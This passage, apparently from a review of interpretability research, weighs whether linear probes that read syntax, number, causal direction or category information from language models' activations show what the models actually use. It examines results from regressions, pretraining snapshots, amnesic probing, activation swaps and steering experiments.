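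A model with richer activations might do better on both measures without using parse trees. To allow for this, they trained a control probe on a task without syntax. It predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors like fastText, and considers only words with the same part of speech. They then fitted

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (syntax probe score) + β₂ × (control probe score)

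with and without the last term.

| Syntax probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² | Slope with control | p-value with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.214 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.048 | 0.700 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe scores 10 points higher is expected to do about 1.3 points better on BLiMP. The adjusted R² of 0.049 means that the structural probe's score explains about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models.

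Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that probing does not predict grammatical performance at all is slightly too strong. With 32 models, the reported slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one.

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately. For subject–verb agreement, where a parse tree should be especially useful, the structural probe's slope was −0.108 and far from significant. The only significant results were for anaphor agreement, where a pronoun such as "herself" has to match the noun it refers to. They suspect a coincidence, because the control probe also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, although it had no training in grammar. That is a reason for caution, but adding the control probe left the structural probe's slope for anaphor agreement almost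 unchanged (0.165 without it and 0.168 with it), so whatever the control measures does not explain that result.

They then checked whether the structural probe had recovered the most important link in each pair from four difficult sets, such as the link between the verb and its subject. In three of the four sets, recovering this link matched success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

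This match rate is harder to interpret than it looks. Let p be the share of sentences where the probe finds the link, and q the share of pairs the model gets right. If the two are unrelated, the expected match rate is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is 50% whenever p or q is 50%. But if p is 95% and q is 50%, the match rate cannot exceed 55%, however closely the two are related. A rate of about 50% could therefore mean that the link is irrelevant, or that the probe finds it much more often than the model gets the pair right.

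Another test, by Agarwal and colleagues, checked within each model whether parse scores were higher on pairs the model got right than on pairs it got wrong. The difference was significant in at least five models for only 8 of the 67 sets. This test comes closer to showing whether models use the syntax that the probe finds, but the score covers the whole tree, including links that do not affect the pair. Sentences from the same template also tend to have similar trees, which leaves less variation to explain the model's mistakes.

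### What a regression across models can reveal

The regression shows that researchers mostly can't use syntax probes to predict which of these 32 models will do better on grammar.

Comparing probe accuracy with task accuracy across models cannot show whether a particular model uses the parse information in its activations. Suppose two models both identify the subject in 95% of sentences and always use it to choose the verb, so both get 95% of pairs right. The probe recovers 85% of the parse links in one model, which encodes them in a form that suits the probe, but only 70% in the other. Across many such models, the slope of task accuracy against probe accuracy would be zero, even though every model uses the information.

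The opposite mistake is also possible, because larger models might have more readable parse trees and better grammar for unrelated reasons. That would produce a positive slope even if no model used the trees. The control probe guards against this only to the extent that it captures those reasons.

Agarwal and colleagues call the syntax that probes can read a "mechanism", but they measured only whether it was decodable and ran no interventions. Their results are a good reason not to treat a probe score as a measure of ability, but they are weak evidence that any one model doesn't use parse trees.

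### Subject number before the model can express it

The best evidence that a model can encode information it does not output comes from early in pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied snapshots of Pythia models from different points in training.

A language model's last step is the readout, a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a token by multiplying its row, w, with the final activation vector, h. It therefore prefers "are" to "is" when

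h · (w_are − w_is) > 0

The model's choice between two words is a linear classifier with weights set by pretraining. The choice depends only on the direction in the activations that those weights define, whereas a probe can learn to use any direction. A probe can therefore detect information about singular and plural that lies along another direction and does not affect the choice.

The test used 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". In Pythia-6.9B, the probe's accuracy at identifying the subject's number rose from 0.60 before training to 0.93 at step 512, when the model's accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" was still at chance (0.50). By step 2,000, both accuracies were 1.00.

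The probe probably did not learn the task by itself. It did much worse before pretraining, and a classifier given only the words of the prompt stayed near chance. The test nouns were also absent from the probe's training items, so it could not have memorised which of them were plural. At step 512, the activations at "cabinet" therefore carried the number of "keys", but the model did not yet use it to choose the verb. "Knows but does not say" is a fair description of the model if "knows" means only that its activations carry the information.

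He et al. argue that the readout develops later than the activations. When they gave the activations of early snapshots to later readouts, next-word prediction often improved. But none of the other intermediate readouts they tried could choose the right verb at step 512, and the best scored 0.49. The readout's later development therefore does not fully explain the gap on this task, and the activations probably had to change as well.

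Some gaps between probe and model accuracy remained at the end of training. After prompts like "The author that admires the senators", the probe identified the subject's number perfectly in Pythia-1B, but the model chose the right verb only 79% of the time. The probe's task may have been easier, since "admires" also shows that the subject is singular.

### Number comparisons that the probe can make itself

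The same study found an even larger gap for prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" In the fully trained Pythia-6.9B, the probe's accuracy was 1.00, compared with 0.63 for the model's output. For questions about which number is smaller, the figures were 1.00 and 0.45. These results could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model has hidden knowledge of arithmetic.

However, on the three numeric tasks the probes already scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the model had any training. He and colleagues had kept each pair of numbers out of either the training or the test items, but individual numbers appeared in both. There were 1,000 pairs of numbers from 2 to 99, so each number appeared in about 20 pairs. From these, a probe can learn a value v for each number and compute

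score = v(second number) − v(first number)

The score is positive when the second number is greater. The probe can do the comparison itself as long as the random network preserves which number came first and which came second.

The better explanation for most of this score is that the probe learned the task. Training raised accuracy to 1.00, but perhaps only by making the numbers easier to identify. He and colleagues rightly say that these results do not show the model encodes the comparison. Testing the probe on numbers missing from its training items would be more informative, because the probe could not have learned their values separately.

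### Parallel passages in sermons and stories

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise parallels between texts. One task used Latin sermons by Augustine, who often repeated a grammatical pattern or reversed it. Given one passage, the model or probe had to rank others from the same sermon by how closely they paralleled it. The measure was mean average precision, which is 1 when all the true parallels come first.

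| Method | Score on the sermons |
|---|---|
| Distance between passages in the text | 0.98 |
| Trained probe on Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 |
| Similarity of Llama's activations, with no training | 0.89 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.90 |
| Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 |
| Prompting Llama-3.2-1B | 0.18 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that Llama encodes the parallels but cannot use this knowledge when prompted. The distance baseline suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the probe relied on how close passages were to each other, since parallel passages are usually close together. The researchers gave Llama the whole sermon when they recorded its activations, so nearby passages may have similar activations whether or not they are parallel. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove this cue, so the probe had information that the prompted model lacked.

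The prompted model's score of 0.18 is also about what random guessing would give with one correct answer among 20 candidates. Llama may have been unable to follow the instructions, which asked it to score all 20 passages and explain its top three choices. The results from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that a model can find the parallels without the order, but not that Llama's activations contain them. Researchers could test whether they do by choosing non-parallel passages that are as close to the original as the parallel ones.

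In the other task, the model had to match stories that illustrated the same proverb. Llama scored about 0.35 both with a probe and when prompted. The prompted score is roughly chance, since the prompted model ranked a true match above a false one only 49% of the time. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that both methods measure the same ability, although McGovern and colleagues take it as support for probing.

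### Causal direction and yes-or-no answers

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, trained a probe on ordinary causal questions and tested it on 80 causal questions whose answers contradict common sense. A question might describe a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. They conclude that the models encode the answer that the evidence supports but fall back on common sense when they reply.

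The models' answers do not fit this account well. A model that fell back on common sense should do very badly on these questions and very well on ordinary ones, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 50% on these and 54% on ordinary ones. Two other models answered "yes" to all 80 questions and scored 47.5%, the share for which "yes" is correct.

The probe's score is also doubtful evidence of causal knowledge. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels were partly confounded with question format. Each question was paired with a version that swapped the cause and effect, so the probe may have detected the order of the two names. When they trained probes on one phrasing and tested them on another, accuracy averaged only 67%.

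Changing the question gives better evidence that the model has more information than its yes-or-no answers show. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose between two causal arrows, such as "smoking → cancer" and "cancer → smoking", it was right 98.8% of the time. The correct arrow was always option A, but a general preference for A is unlikely to explain the result, because the model chose A less than 40% of the time in a multiple-choice version of the yes-or-no question, where A was also correct.

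Ding and Zhang also wrote six controlled families of 24 problems each. In two families, one thing directly causes another. In the other four it does not, because the two share a common cause or only occur together, or because the text uses the word "cause" when the stated evidence contradicts it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's own answers were both right on every problem. These results therefore show no gap between the two, although Ding and Zhang say that the gap survives this control.

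One family of problems, those about mere correlation, was sensitive to changes in wording. When the wording mentioned the intervention first, the model answered 37.5% of these problems correctly, and the probe was right on 16.7%. Neither result supports a claim of hidden knowledge in this case.

They found the reverse gap when they left two families out of the probe's training. On one of them, the probe's accuracy fell to 8.3% while the model's answers remained 100% correct. The probe was reading the last layer, which must have contained the necessary information, because the model's own readout is also a linear classifier and gets every answer right from that layer. The trained probe must therefore have learned a different cue, one that usually led to wrong answers on that family.

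### Transfer as a test of abstraction

Even if a probe can detect a property and the model's answers reflect it, the model may not have learned an abstraction it can reuse in new cases. Researchers can test for reuse by training a model on one task and checking whether this improves its performance on another task that uses the same concept but different vocabulary.

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, did this with two older language models, T5 and GPT-2. They used three tasks, all of which involved translating sentences into a formal notation:

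- Task A has a particular grammar and a vocabulary of randomly chosen words.
- Task B has the same grammar but different words. Its training sentences contain at most two levels of nesting, while its test sentences contain up to twelve or put modifiers in unfamiliar positions.
- Task C has the same words as task A, but the output grammar reverses the order within each rule.

If training on A teaches the grammar, it should help with B. Training on C gives the model similar practice at translation but with the wrong grammar, so it should help much less. The table shows the percentage of B's test sentences that each model translated exactly right.

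| Model | Trained on B only | Trained on A, then B | Trained on C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 18.7 | 71.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-2 | 8.0 | 47.9 | 8.1 |
| T5 without pretraining | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2 without pretraining | 5.1 | 6.8 | 4.7 |

This is strong evidence that the pretrained models carried something about the grammar from A to B. General practice at translation can't explain the gain, because C provided that too.

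The models without pretraining scored more than 98% on new examples of task A, yet gained almost nothing on B. Even in the pretrained T5, the benefit to B took about 48,000 training steps longer than accuracy on A to approach its final level. A behavioural test on A alone would not have revealed either result.

The models received further training on B, so the gain shows that A made B easier to learn, but not that a single internal variable served both tasks. To look for one, An and colleagues identified 36 attention heads (the units that move information between words) that seemed most important for the grammar. When they prevented these heads from changing during training on B, T5's accuracy rose from 92.8% to 96.6%. Freezing 36 randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This fits the idea that the model reused for B what those heads had learned from A, although the difference is small.

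In 2026, Ding and Zhang instead tested transfer by applying a probe to new material while leaving the model unchanged. They trained the probe on causal questions about real things and tested it on two sets of questions about invented words. Its accuracy on the two sets was 84% and 91% at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, but 51% and 61% at layer 16. They chose layer 24 after seeing the results. A learned abstraction requires both a variable that stays the same across surface forms, which this experiment tests, and learning that carries over to a new task, which the experiment by An and colleagues tests.

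### Four combinations of decodability and sensitivity

The table shows which explanations are still possible after a researcher has tested both the probe and the model's answers. Neither test replaces an intervention or a test on inputs unlike the pretraining data.

| Can the probe read the property? | Does the output respond to it? | Hypotheses that remain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the property; or its output follows a surface cue that goes along with the property; or the probe and the output rely on different information | The six controlled families of causal problems |
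| Yes | No | The model holds the property but does not use it; or it cannot express it in the required format; or the probe computes the property or reads a surface cue | Subject number at step 512, and number comparisons |
| No | Yes | The model holds the property in a form or place that the probe misses; or the probe learned the wrong cue; or the output follows a surface cue and the model does not represent the property | Causal problems from a family left out of the probe's training |
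| No | No | The model lacks the property; or it holds the property in a form that neither the probe nor the output can use; or both tests are too hard or badly designed | The brittle family of causal problems |

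## Experiments that test whether the model uses what a probe reads

Comparing a probe's results with the model's answers leaves several explanations open. To choose between them, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the output.

In several such experiments, networks made little or no use of properties that probes could read easily. However, an intervention can fail even when the model uses the property, and it can appear to succeed when the model doesn't normally use it.

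### Training on data where the property cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a network encodes a property only when its task requires it. They trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000, so that tense couldn't help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on a random sample of equal size, in which tense varied. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table shows how accurate their probes were on one of the networks, where guessing would give 50%.

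| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Number of the subject | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Number of the object | 76.11% | 75.48% |

The probes read each property almost equally well in both cases. They could not have done this by memorising words, because the relevant words in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training sentences.

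Much of the information came from the GloVe word vectors the networks started with, which already carry information about tense and number from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors and trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense and from 76.5% to 67.7% for the number of the subject. The pretrained vectors account for about two thirds of the tense probe's lead over chance and a third of the subject-number probe's lead. Even with random vectors, making tense constant hardly changed accuracy (63.1%, compared with 63.8% when tense varied).

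They also made an artificial task in which one string of letters "follows" from another if both start with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c, which was irrelevant to the task, into half of the strings at random. A probe could still predict well above chance whether a string contained c. Smaller networks solved the task equally well but kept less information about c, so a network with spare capacity may retain information that it doesn't need.

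These experiments show that a probe can decode a property even when it was useless for the network's training task. They leave open whether a network uses properties that could help with its task. Almost any property of a text might help a language model predict the next word, so researchers can rarely make a property useless during pretraining. They usually intervene on the trained model instead.

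### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's activations and checked whether it could still predict words. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activation vectors.
2. Remove the part of each vector that the probe reads. If the probe reads along a single direction w of length one, replace each vector h with h − (w · h)w. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every vector, so it can't tell them apart.
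3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors. It may find other directions that still carry the property, so remove those too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always giving the most common label.

Removing anything from the activations may harm word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues ran a control in which they removed the same number of random directions instead. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. The "coarse" set of part-of-speech tags has 12 labels and the "fine" set has 45.

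| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 76.00% | 94.12% | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.50% | 94.12% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.34% | 94.12% | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 94.00% | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Phrase starts | 85.12% | 94.00% | 94.21% | 93.75% |
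| Phrase ends | 83.09% | 94.00% | 94.32% | 93.86% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. This is good evidence that something in the part-of-speech directions matters for predicting words.

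The result for grammatical links is much less informative. INLP removed up to 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions to erase them, and removing that many random directions was almost as harmful.

BERT's accuracy started at 94% in these tests because its input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, accuracy was about 57% before they removed anything. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered it to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it to 55%. The drop was largest for grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. With the word hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for random directions, so phrase boundaries may matter slightly when BERT predicts a hidden word.

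Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (a rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). But they tested only six properties, so a rank correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.8 to 0.8. The accuracies are also hard to compare across properties, because always guessing the most common label would score 86% for named entities but only 11% for grammatical links.

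The results for phrase boundaries are stronger evidence than this correlation, because one clear counterexample shows that a model need not use what a probe can read. However, Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them in the last one.

### More precise removal

INLP removes so many directions that it probably also destroys unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the BERT experiments with INLP and two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other labels to the average vector of that label. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could read. After either method, probes did about as well as always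 giving the most common label.

The table shows BERT's word prediction accuracy, which was 94.12% before any removal. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy after removing the property, and the second is the accuracy after removing an equal number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical links | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% / 4.67% | 14.60% / 4.86% | 72.95% / 90.21% |
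| Mean projection | 79.49% / 93.98% | 65.39% / 93.85% | 86.87% / 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% / 93.71% | 70.96% / 94.01% | 90.18% / 93.95% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of the three cases. With the newer methods, removing the property always did more harm than removing random directions, which did almost none.

The case that BERT uses parts of speech is now stronger, but the effect is smaller than it first seemed. BERT loses 4 to 7 points when the coarse labels are removed, rather than the 32 first reported. Most of the original drop probably came from other information that INLP destroyed. The newer methods may also leave traces that BERT can use but a linear probe can't read, in which case they understate the effect.

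Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries, because the data were unavailable and they expected no method to show an effect. A retest would be worth doing, since phrase boundaries are the main example here of a property that BERT encodes but doesn't seem to use.

### Removal from earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and ran the rest of BERT as usual. This let them check the pipeline account, in which BERT processes parts of speech in its early layers and named entities in later ones.

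When BERT could see the word it was predicting, removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered its accuracy most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points, although a probe could read them with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. Removing information about named entities also lowered accuracy most at layer 11, by 31 points. These late peaks fit the pipeline for named entities but not for parts of speech. When the word was hidden, removing parts of speech had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the end of the network.

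Removing a property therefore does not reliably do the most harm in the layers where the property is easiest to read. But these experiments used INLP, so some of the harm may again come from removing other information.

They also don't test whether BERT uses the results of one step to carry out the next. Researchers could test this by removing part-of-speech information from an early layer with a more precise method, then checking whether later layers still compute the grammatical links.

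### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers can make a sharper prediction by replacing a value than by removing it, because a proposed mechanism should imply a particular output for the new value. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at a location L and then adds z.

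To test this, a researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and saves the activations at L, which should stand for 9. The researcher then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activations at L with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 9 and 3 and outputs 12. If later layers don't use L, the network still outputs 6.

Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. If the outputs match the predictions for every pair of inputs, and the same holds for the location that stores z, they call the proposed procedure a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing a step in the procedure always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

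They also give an example of a network that computes x + y but doesn't use it, so a probe succeeds and a swap changes nothing. As with the lookup and adding networks, even a successful swap doesn't show how the network arrived at x + y.

Geiger and colleagues then applied both methods to BERT, which they had trained further on artificial sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The task was to give the logical relation between the two sentences, and BERT was right on 88.5% of a difficult test set. One way to find this relation is to compare the matching phrases first and then combine the results. Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT computes the relation between the two object phrases and uses it in its answer. For example, "odd idea" is a special case of "idea".

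Probes could read this relation at nearly every location tested, and the selectivity results were similar. Swaps had the predicted effect at only a few locations. Probing alone would not have singled out the best of these, which was at layer 4, on the adjective in the first sentence's object phrase.

The match between BERT and the proposed procedure was only partial. Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 sentence pairs and looked for the largest group in which every swap gave the predicted answer. The test is fairly lenient because many swaps should leave the answer unchanged, and swaps at a location that has no effect on BERT's answer always do. Each group needed to include only one swap that should change the answer. Stronger evidence for the match is that the groups were much smaller for a recurrent network that got only 46% of the test set right.

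BERT had also seen the correct relations between the smaller phrases during training. Without them, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The result shows that BERT can learn to use such intermediate steps, but not that it would have found them without help.

### Moving a city to another country

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) compared reading a property with changing it in newer models. They studied relations such as "Paris is part of France" in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They used only relations that the models already knew. They fitted their method on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others.

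For each category, such as France, the researchers computed a direction in the activations of its members. They read a city's country by checking which country's direction best matched the city's activations. To change the country from France to Germany, they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany at every layer. The change counted as successful if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table shows averages over the five domains.

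| Model | Correct readings | Successful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 30% |

The relations can be read about equally well from all the models, but the change works almost twice as often in the best model as in the worst. The domain matters even more. For research topics, 53% to 69% of readings were correct, but no more than 19% of changes succeeded in any model.

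The successes are unlikely to be side effects of disturbing the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, random changes of the same size succeeded about 0.1% of the time.

The low success rate in Qwen3 14B doesn't mean that the model doesn't use these relations, because success depends heavily on how researchers choose the direction. In a separate comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues' method succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 35% for directions from a linear classifier and 16% for simple category averages. Anyone who tried only the averages would have concluded that Llama hardly uses the relations. Qwen3 14B may similarly use a direction that Sakata and colleagues' method doesn't find.

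When Sakata and colleagues fitted their method on one domain and applied it to another, its readings often stayed fairly accurate, but its interventions became much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. A probe that transfers to new material may therefore be reading a shared cue that has little effect on the model's answers.

Changing the country sometimes changed the model's answers about larger regions too. After the researchers changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, the model preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia. In the experiments where all three levels should have changed, Llama 3.1 8B switched to the new country 30% of the time, to the new region 56% and to the new continent 63%. If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should not change twice as often as the country. The directions probably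 also carry some information about the region and continent. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the model works step by step from country to continent.

### Early readability in Pythia

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when reading and steering become possible during pretraining. It used six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, eight snapshots of each from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four kinds of task. At every model size, probes for the target property had an AUROC of at least 0.990 from step 1,000 onward. The AUROC of the models' own answer scores took much longer to rise, and in the largest model it went from 0.524 to 0.909 over training.

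Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length one, to the activations and measured whether the model's preference for the correct answer increased. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, the effect was indistinguishable from that of random directions of the same length. About two of the 48 would be expected to differ from random directions by chance. Five did, and in four of those, adding the probe's direction made the answers worse.

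Xun concludes that the models' activations increasingly encode the property, while the output depends less and less on that information. There are two reasons to doubt this.

One possible explanation is that the probes are reading surface features, in which case there is no reason why pushing along their directions should change the answer. Probes were already almost perfect at every model size at step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Xun describes the tasks as controlled contrasts between answer formats, so a probe might only need to recognise the wording or layout of a prompt. Probes trained by He and colleagues had already done well on number comparisons in untrained Pythia models. Xun's snapshots don't include an untrained network, which would have been a useful baseline, as would a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt.

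The other is that the steering test may have been too insensitive. The largest effect at any size was 0.016, but random directions typically had effects of 0.029 and 0.033 in the two largest models. Like the steering test on Qwen3-14B, this one could have missed a real effect. Xun, who reports these noise levels, also found that stronger pushes made no difference, which is some evidence that the push wasn't too weak.

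The size of the push relative to the activations also changed over time. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length one was about 26 times the typical size at the start and less than half of it at the end.

### The best direction to read and the best direction to push

A linear probe's direction is the one that best separates two groups of inputs, which may not be the direction in which their activations differ on average. Suppose a layer holds two numbers:

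h₁ = c + n
h₂ = n

Here c is the concept, either +1 or −1, and n is something unrelated, such as the text's topic. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂, which equals c, so its direction is (1, −1). But the c = +1 and c = −1 groups differ on average only in h₁, so the difference between their averages points along (1, 0).

A push of length one along the probe's direction raises h₁ by 0.71 and lowers h₂ by 0.71. If later layers take the concept from h₁ and the topic from h₂, this push changes the concept less than a push of the same length along (1, 0) would, and it also disturbs the topic. If later layers instead compute the concept as h₁ − h₂, the push along the probe's direction changes the concept more. The probe's accuracy is the same in both cases.

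Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared these options in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tried a series of directions that ran from one suited to separating the groups to the difference between the group averages:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. The larger λ is, the closer w is to Δμ. To make the comparison fair, each push was scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

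*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes steer much better when researchers restrict them to directions that strongly affect later layers, and that these probes still detect the concept almost as well. A failure to steer along an ordinary probe's direction, as in Xun's experiments, is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads.

A better choice of direction doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including a probe's weights and the difference between averages. In these small tests, all seven changed the outputs, but none changed them in the intended way.

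In other cases, the probe's direction clearly affects the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing a truth probe's direction from one layer changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing just 16 features that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output changed it on 12.1%, compared with 0.7% for random features.

### How interventions can mislead

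**Correlated properties.** Removing a property also removes anything the probe can't separate from it. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its grammatical role. Removing random directions doesn't control for this, because random directions have no particular connection with position.

Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse parts of speech, so the missing labels could account for the damage. But the retraining may have helped, since it raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when they had removed nothing.

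Some properties may be impossible to remove without disrupting other activity in the model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a model's failures on medical questions. Erasing the concept a probe had found lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, which the study attributes to overlap with activity needed for the task.

An intervention can produce activations that no real input would produce. For example, a push of 26 times the typical size might do this. The network's output may then be weak evidence of how it normally works.

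**Dormant pathways.** An intervention can also make a network use a route that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three internal numbers. For an input x, they are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The network never uses h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so only h₃ matters.

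Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and swaps in activations from x = 3, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. This direction weights h₁ and h₂ equally, so the swap raises each of them by 1. The internal numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same output that swapping h₃ would have produced. The effect comes from h₂, which no real input changes, but the researcher might conclude that the network stores x in this direction and uses it there.

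A simple check is to replace both h₁ and h₂ with their values from the other input. They become 3 and 0, and the output stays at 1. Makelov and colleagues also recommend leaving out the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, here h₁, and swapping only the rest. In this example, the effect then disappears because h₂ is zero for both inputs.

The same thing can happen in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from Makelov and colleagues in which swapping along one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Swapping the MLP's entire output had a small opposite effect (8%). Other researchers have replied that these effects can still be meaningful. Such effects may show what the network can do, but they are poor evidence of what it does on ordinary inputs.

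A network may hold the same information in two places, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Removing one copy then doesn't change the answer, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

Later layers can also rebuild what an intervention has removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, while BERT could see the word, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later layers could still use words that reveal their part of speech. An intervention that has no effect is therefore stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the property if the researcher has checked that the property stays absent from later layers.

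The results apply only to the kinds of input the researchers used. Geiger and colleagues say their explanation of BERT is valid only for the group of examples on which the swaps worked. In the experiments on hierarchies, changes that worked in one domain often failed in another.

### What a probe adds to an intervention

Researchers can use probes to check that an intervention removed the intended property and left other properties unchanged, as Harding's test for use requires. Probes on later layers can also show whether the network has rebuilt the property.

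A probe can also test the intermediate steps of a proposed mechanism. In an interchange intervention, a researcher compares only the network's final output with the prediction. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) point out that this doesn't directly check whether the network's internal states match the steps of the explanation. They propose translating the activations after each step into the explanation's terms, much as a probe does, and checking that they have the predicted values. They also propose testing whether the network's output stays the same when parts of the network are replaced with the corresponding steps of the explanation.

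They recommend testing the steps both separately and in sequence, because small errors can add up. If an explanation has ten steps and each is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, each step is 95% accurate by itself, but the whole explanation is wrong on half of the inputs.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe reduced its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed it every time but left the probe's score at 101.8.

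Palit and colleagues conclude that the model detects concepts and produces tokens through separable mechanisms. But part of this separation comes from their test, which excluded the features that contributed to both. Removing those shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 points and changed the next token in 38% of prompts. For a truthfulness probe, removing the shared features changed the next token in 67% of prompts. The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, since detecting toxicity might affect the output only several words later.

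## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

An intervention shows what a model uses on the inputs tested, but not whether its competence extends to inputs unlike its pretraining data. Showing that it does requires knowing roughly what that data contained, establishing that the test inputs lie outside it, and measuring the model's performance on them.

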